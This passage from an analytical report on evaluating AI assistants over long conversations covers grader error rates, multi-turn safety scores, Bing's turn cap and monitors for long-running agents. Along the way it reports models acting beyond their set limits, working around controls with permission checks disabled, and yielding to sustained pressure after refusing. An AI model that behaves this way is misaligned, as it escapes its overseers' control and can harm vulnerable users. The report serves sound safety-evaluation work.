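Both Fan and colleagues and Qi and colleagues tested automated graders against human labels. Two safety benchmarks, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), did the same. *HINTBench* covers only harm that an agent causes by its own mistakes, without an attacker.

| Benchmark | Runs | Average length | Labels |
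|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 1,000, all synthetic | 9 turns | Safe or unsafe for the whole run, with no step labels; two reviewers checked each run |
| HINTBench | 596, mostly synthetic | 24 steps | Risky steps and their types; three people had to accept each synthetic run |
| AgentProcessBench | 1,000 from real agents | 8.5 steps | Every step; two people labelled each run |
| TrajErrBench, from the TRAJDEBUG paper | 486, all failed | 29 steps (customer service), 120 (coding) | The decisive step; at least two of three people agreed |

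On ATBench, GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs but, judging from its published scores, also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Flash caught 71% of the unsafe runs and flagged about 18% of the safe ones. Graders would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary conversations, because ATBench pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. In a safe version, for example, the agent may read a malicious instruction and ignore it.

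The judges were much worse at explaining what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 identified the type of unsafe behaviour in 13.5% of the unsafe runs, whereas people matched the official label 67% of the time on a sample of 50.

HINTBench scores graders out of 100 with a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 at separating risky runs from safe ones, compared with 91 for people. The best models scored about 60 at locating the risky steps and people scored 90, with any answer within three steps counted as correct. When graders also had to name the exact type of error from a list of 12, no model scored above 38 and people scored 73. The lowest scores therefore reflect difficulty classifying errors as well as finding them. Newer models have replaced all the models tested and may do better.

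Wang and colleagues also cut each risky run off just after its first risky action, which is close to what a grader sees in a step-level test. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 88% of the risky runs when it read them whole, but only about 40% when it read the shortened versions. Part of the drop occurred because the model flagged fewer runs overall, and its false alarm rate also fell, from about 24% to 7%. The whole runs also contained more than two risky steps on average, which gave the model more chances to notice a problem. Even so, a grader may need evidence from later in the run. If the assistant refunds the wrong order, the clearest sign may be the customer's complaint two messages later.

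Graders are worse at finding where a run first went wrong than at judging its individual steps. In AgentProcessBench, the best of 20 graders, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or its absence, in only 65.8% of runs. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points on single steps and by 11 to 22 points on the first error, depending on the grader.

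Some of this larger drop comes from multiplying per-step error rates, because a grader looking for the first error must also pass every correct step before it. If the grader has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, it will flag at least one step in 15% of flawless eight-step runs and 33% of flawless 20-step runs. A tester who fails every run with a flagged step could therefore conclude that the assistant gets worse in long conversations when only the number of false alarms has grown.

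The method in *TRAJDEBUG* looks for mistakes that it can support with quotations from the run, checks which ones the agent repaired, and chooses the decisive error from the rest. It named the exact step in 53% of the customer-service failures and 24% of the coding failures (21 of 86). Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one ordinary prompt, scored almost the same on customer service but found the step in 15 of the coding failures. All the graders were told that the runs had failed, so these results don't show whether they would have detected the failures themselves.

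### What grader errors do to a failure rate

Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 conversations are failures, and the judge flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the good conversations. It then flags 80 failures and 198 of the 9,900 good conversations. The reported failure rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate, and 71% of the flags are false.

| True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Share of flags that are false |
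|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 18% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |

False alarms matter more as failures become rarer, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds for harmful posts. If the shop cut the assistant's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall only from 2.8% to 2.1%.

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which dates from 1978. For failures, it is:

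true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, 0.78% divided by 78% gives the true rate of 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a sample that people have labelled, but for rare failures the sample has to be large. If people label 200 good conversations and the judge flags four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.6% to 5%. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to 2.8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. The formula divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is then close to zero.

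A person may find it easier to check all 278 flags, which would confirm the 80 real failures among them. The other 20 failures are among the 9,722 unflagged conversations, about one in 486, so reading a few hundred of those would reveal little. To measure what share of failures the grader catches, the tester needs a collection of known failures, perhaps saved from earlier tests.

Misses also weaken claims based on clean runs. Fifty-nine clean runs support a failure rate below 5% only if the judge catches every failure. If it catches 80%, the tester needs 74 clean runs to support the same claim. False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of good runs, even a flawless assistant would get through 59 runs without a flag only 30% of the time.

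If the grader misses every failure, the reported failure rate is zero and the formula can't recover the true rate. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), an automated check of a coffee company's ordering assistant passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The judge was only partly responsible for the missed failures. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125, but the automated check ignored its scores and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken fixed rule. The score sheet also had no category for mistakes about the shopping cart or order confirmation, so 113 of 114 notes on those subjects were filed under "brand voice". The paper concludes that the judge was better at faults visible in one turn than at those spread over several. However, results from this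 scoring system can't show which faults the judge failed to notice.

### Grading the outcome or the process

A grader that checks only the final records can miss serious faults. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries such as banking and insurance. Of the 840 runs, 69% ended with the right records, but only 14% also followed every required procedure. In one example, an agent files a bank dispute correctly but doesn't tell the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation. No action in that run is wrong by itself, so to catch the failure a grader has to know that the agent was required to give that notice.

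An overly harsh judge doesn't seem to explain the gap. The published figures imply that an expert passed 27 of 120 runs on procedure and the judge passed 33 of the same runs, although the team had tuned the judge on them. The choice of rules matters more. When GPT-5.4 submitted requests itself instead of leaving that to a program, the share of its runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. When Yu and colleagues dropped the rules about how to submit a request, the share rose to 18.3%.

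*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that grading only the final reply overstated success by about 11 percentage points for four systems. Some of that gap is a reason to check the records as well as the reply, but checking both is still grading the outcome.

The case for grading only outcomes is that many procedural faults are harmless and people disagree about them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counts 449 cases in which Claude broke its instructions by writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Fan and colleagues told their graders to accept that behaviour. But *Willful Disobedience* also found 11 cases in which the agent did arithmetic without the required calculator, which could eventually produce a wrong refund.

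Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that judges sometimes invent requirements that the task never contained. Their human annotators agreed more about outcomes than about process. Agreement was 0.53–0.57 for outcomes and 0.36–0.45 for process, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Language models can misjudge outcomes too. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built passed only 1% of the failed runs in one set of web tasks, but it marked 32% of the successful ones as failures. If 1% of the shop's runs actually failed, a verifier with those error rates would mark about 33% as failures. People also missed failures. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure.

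Process grades also help show why a run failed. *OpenClawBench* (2026) notes that a run can fail without any mistake by the agent, for example when a tool is unavailable. In *AgentLens* (2026), 55% of failed coding runs had stayed fairly close to an approach known to work, which suggests that a small repair might have made them succeed. Qi and colleagues gave an agent advice drawn from its earlier failures and then tested it on new tasks. Their percentages correspond to ten more successes in 176 tasks, compared with two more when the advice came from an ordinary prompt.

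Fan and colleagues tested whether step grades help choose the best of eight attempts at a task. With their strongest combination of grader and method, adding step grades to a verdict on the outcome raised the success rate from 56.6% to 64.2%. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/53, so the gain was probably four tasks out of 53.

The shop can check refund amounts and the order of required steps in ordinary code, which avoids many of the judge's errors. But code covers only part of the process. In CXBench, 466 runs reached the right outcome by a faulty process. Fixed rules caught 137 of them, and the other 329 failed only on the judge's reading of the conversation.

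## What developers found in testing and after deployment

Developers of large models also test whole conversations before release, and some publish the scores beside those for single messages. After release, developers learn from users about conversations far longer than the ones they tested.

### Single messages and whole conversations in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, covers both single-turn and multi-turn tests. In the single-turn tests, the model receives one harmful request and passes if its reply doesn't help with the harm. For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays this user and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. The tested model passes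 only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

The first two columns of scores below are for the model alone. The third is for the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which adds a *system prompt* (standing instructions at the start of the context).

| Risk area | Single messages | Whole conversations | Whole conversations on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
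| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Elections | 99.7% | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 shows much the same pattern. The model scored between 99% and 100% on single messages in all three areas, but in conversations it scored 69% on self-harm, 86% on child safety and 91% on elections. The gap is largest for self-harm in both cards, but Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas, because each has its own marking scheme.

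The 2026 cards don't give a standard number of turns for these tests, and the election conversations vary in length. The 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 15 turns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that this was too few, especially for self-harm, because the cases reported in the press always involved many more.

If conversations still average about 15 turns, the multiplication rule roughly estimates how much of the gap comes from having more chances to fail. At the single-message failure rates, 90% of self-harm conversations, 98.5% of child-safety conversations and 95% of election conversations would pass. The actual election score is close enough to its estimate that chance could explain the difference, but the other two scores are far below theirs.

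That doesn't show that length made the model worse, because the simulated user becomes more manipulative as the conversation goes on, so later messages are harder than the ones in the single-turn test. The marking also differs. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of an earlier Anthropic card, mentions that graders of self-harm conversations also looked at whether the model referred the user to crisis support. A conversation can therefore fail for a milder fault than helping with self-harm. To isolate the effect of the history, Anthropic would need to send the same final message with and without the earlier turns and mark both replies the same way.

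### How much the scores depend on the test

For the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced the model that played the user and graded the conversations. The new simulated user was more persuasive, the new grader was slightly stricter, and Anthropic also adjusted a few marking schemes. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 94% on self-harm conversations in its own card, according to *Section 8*, but scored 54% (±14) on the revised test. The revision lowered its score by about as much as the gap between Fable 5.1's scores on single messages and on conversations.

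The margins of error are wide because the tests are small. A margin of 14 points around 60% implies only about 50 conversations. The election suite in the July card had 120, but Anthropic produced them by running 12 scenarios ten times each. Conversations from the same scenario probably tend to pass or fail together, so the score is weaker evidence about other election requests than a score from 120 unrelated conversations would be.

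Single-message scores also don't show which model will do best in conversation. Of the five models in the September card, Claude Mythos 5 had the highest self-harm score for single messages (99.67%) and the lowest for conversations (54%). Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest for single messages (98.80%) and the second-highest for conversations (63%). The order of the conversation scores may be due to chance, but the single-message scores all lie within one percentage point of each other, so they could hardly have shown a difference of 10 or 20 points in conversation.

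Single-message tests would also have hidden the value of a safeguard. The claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5.1's self-harm score from 60% to 94% in conversations, but only from 99.3% to 100% on single messages. A developer who tested only single messages might have left those instructions out. The same prompt had no measurable effect on election conversations, where the score went from 90% to 88%.

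The gap between single-message and conversation results can be small, at least in tests of this kind. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, responded safely to all 300 harmful single messages about elections and behaved appropriately in 99% of the election conversations, up from 93% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

### What went wrong as the conversations continued

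Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and found that, in long exchanges, Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says these patterns were not pervasive but lists them as an area for improvement. In a small number of conversations, Opus 4.8 refused correctly at first, then gave in to sustained pressure, often describing its earlier caution as excessive.

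One Opus 4.8 test shows why the order of messages matters. An adult asked about private messaging with a minor, and the model advised against hiding the messages from the girl's parents. The user then claimed to be her parent. The model accepted this without checking it against the earlier messages and explained how to change her parental controls. Anthropic notes that such instructions are easy to find elsewhere. The reply would be acceptable if a parent had asked in a single message, so it would rightly pass a step-level test that left out the history.

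One simulated user repeatedly rephrased a request for a list of political supporters with invented identities. Fable 5.1 refused each time, but its refusals described how someone could put such a list together. A grader that checked only whether each reply contained the list would have missed these descriptions.

### Microsoft's limit on Bing conversations

The best-known early evidence about long conversations came from users. In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model. Some long sessions went badly wrong. In one that lasted two hours, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

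Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. It also said that very long sessions could confuse the model about which questions it was answering. On 17 February, it limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. When a session reached the limit, the user had to start a new one with an empty history.

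Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. It kept raising them in steps, reaching 30 and 300 by early June. In effect, this was a staged release by conversation length. But Microsoft didn't publish failure rates at each length, and it kept changing the chatbot during those months. The higher limits show that Microsoft had become more confident, but they don't show how the risk at 30 turns compared with the risk at five.

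When Microsoft introduced the cap, it also reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A random sample of 299 conversations would have included about three of that length. The failures that led to the cap occurred in long conversations, so a test of typical use would have included very few of the conversations where they could appear.

### Long conversations with people in distress

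In August 2025, after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

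This example would fit a constant failure rate per message, because more messages give the model more chances to fail. OpenAI made the stronger claim that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, which would mean a rising rate. Some of the laboratory experiments with added text also suggest this, but OpenAI gave no failure rates by length, so outsiders can't check the claim against OpenAI's data. Comparing short and long conversations wouldn't settle the question either, because people in severe distress may write for longer, and their conversations may be harder for the model from the start.

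OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that new training had improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to other people. OpenAI did not publish the scores from before or after the training. If 50% is a relative gain, the self-harm score could have risen from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. It must have started at 67% or lower, since a higher score would pass 100% if it rose by half. If the figure means percentage points, the score started at 50% or lower. Either way, the earlier model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the self-harm cases. OpenAI chose especially difficult cases for the test, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

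### Risks that continue after a reset

Some risks are visible only across several conversations. A user might show signs of wanting to hurt somebody in one conversation, then ask a related question in another, where it looks harmless. Starting each conversation with an empty history makes the results of single-step tests easier to combine, but it also removes the information the model needs to recognise the danger. Bing's cap had the same limitation, because a new session cleared the chatbot's history without changing what the user wanted.

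OpenAI responded by training a model to write *safety summaries*, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe responses 52% more often in cases of harm to others and 39% more often in cases of suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI again gave no baseline.

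The summaries also introduce errors. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A summary that wrongly records a threat could make the model refuse a harmless request weeks later. In everyday chats, though, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. Tests of single steps have to include these summaries too.

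The shop can keep a refund total in its database, but OpenAI has no comparable record of a user's intentions, so it has to rely on a model's account of what the user wrote.

### Failures in an agent that ran for very long periods

Agents can work for hours or days, so long runs are their normal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model designed for such tasks. The model sometimes acted beyond the limits set for it, and at least one of these actions had effects outside the company. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

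OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough for such a model, because each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve, as with twelve refunds of 100 to one customer. OpenAI also blamed its earlier tests for covering shorter runs. A model that keeps trying for longer has more chances to do something unwanted, and a test designed for models that give up sooner may end before the failure occurs.

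OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. This is the clearest sign in OpenAI's account that length itself mattered, apart from giving the models more chances to fail. But the account includes no figures for how quickly the models forgot instructions or how much the training helped.

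OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. The company tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

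The replay is a weak test of how the safeguards handle new situations, because the incidents in it had also shaped those safeguards. The quiet weeks are better evidence because they involved new work, but OpenAI didn't say how many runs they included. For example, 20 independent runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Selected cases and missing totals

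Reports from deployment have an advantage over simulations because the users and the lengths are real. One confirmed case shows that a failure can happen and that the tests missed it, but not how often it happens. A hundred harmful conversations would be 10% of 1,000 long conversations but 0.01% of a million, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published the total number of long conversations. Public cases are also skewed toward failures, because long conversations that go well rarely make the news.

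A developer may publish a rate per completion (one output from the model), which does not give the share of runs affected. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around controls or running with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If each run contains 200 completions, then by the union bound up to 2% of runs could include such an action. The true share could be far lower if the actions cluster in a few runs, or higher if the monitor missed some.

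All these companies report on their own products and choose what to publish. Their admissions deserve more trust than their claims of improvement, since admitting that safeguards fail in long conversations invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits. But an admission can also serve a company's interests. OpenAI already favoured *iterative deployment*, its policy of releasing models in stages and learning from their use, and it presents the incidents with its long-running model as a reason for that policy.

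### Staged release and the people in the first stage

OpenAI argues for staged release on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. On this view, a developer should start with limited access, watch closely and be able to pause or reverse the release. This worked more or less as intended in the trial of the long-running model. The first users were employees, the company was monitoring them, and it stopped the trial before giving more people access. In 2026, Anthropic instead withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its greatly increased capabilities, gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and planned to use the findings in later releases.

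Critics of this approach can object that the first users bear the risk of whatever the tests missed. OpenAI learned partly from conversations with people in crisis that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened. Those people had no reason to think they were part of a test, whereas employees who try out an experimental agent at least know that it is experimental. An internal trial doesn't fully protect outsiders either, as the trial of the long-running model showed.

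A small first stage may also include too few long conversations to show how often they fail. If 1% of conversations are as long as the longest ones on Bing, a trial with 1,000 conversations will include about ten. If none of those ten fails, the developer can rule out only failure rates above 26% for conversations of that length. A week-long trial also can't include a month-long conversation. A developer could expand access after such a trial with good evidence about short conversations and almost none about long ones.

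Raising the length limit in steps, as Microsoft did, partly solves this problem. The shop could start with a cap of five turns and have a colleague approve every refund, then raise the cap only after enough conversations had reached it without a failure. It could correct most of the assistant's mistakes, for instance by paying a customer who received too little. But nobody can undo the effect of harmful advice on a person in crisis, so in that case the developer has a much stronger duty to test long conversations before letting the public have them.
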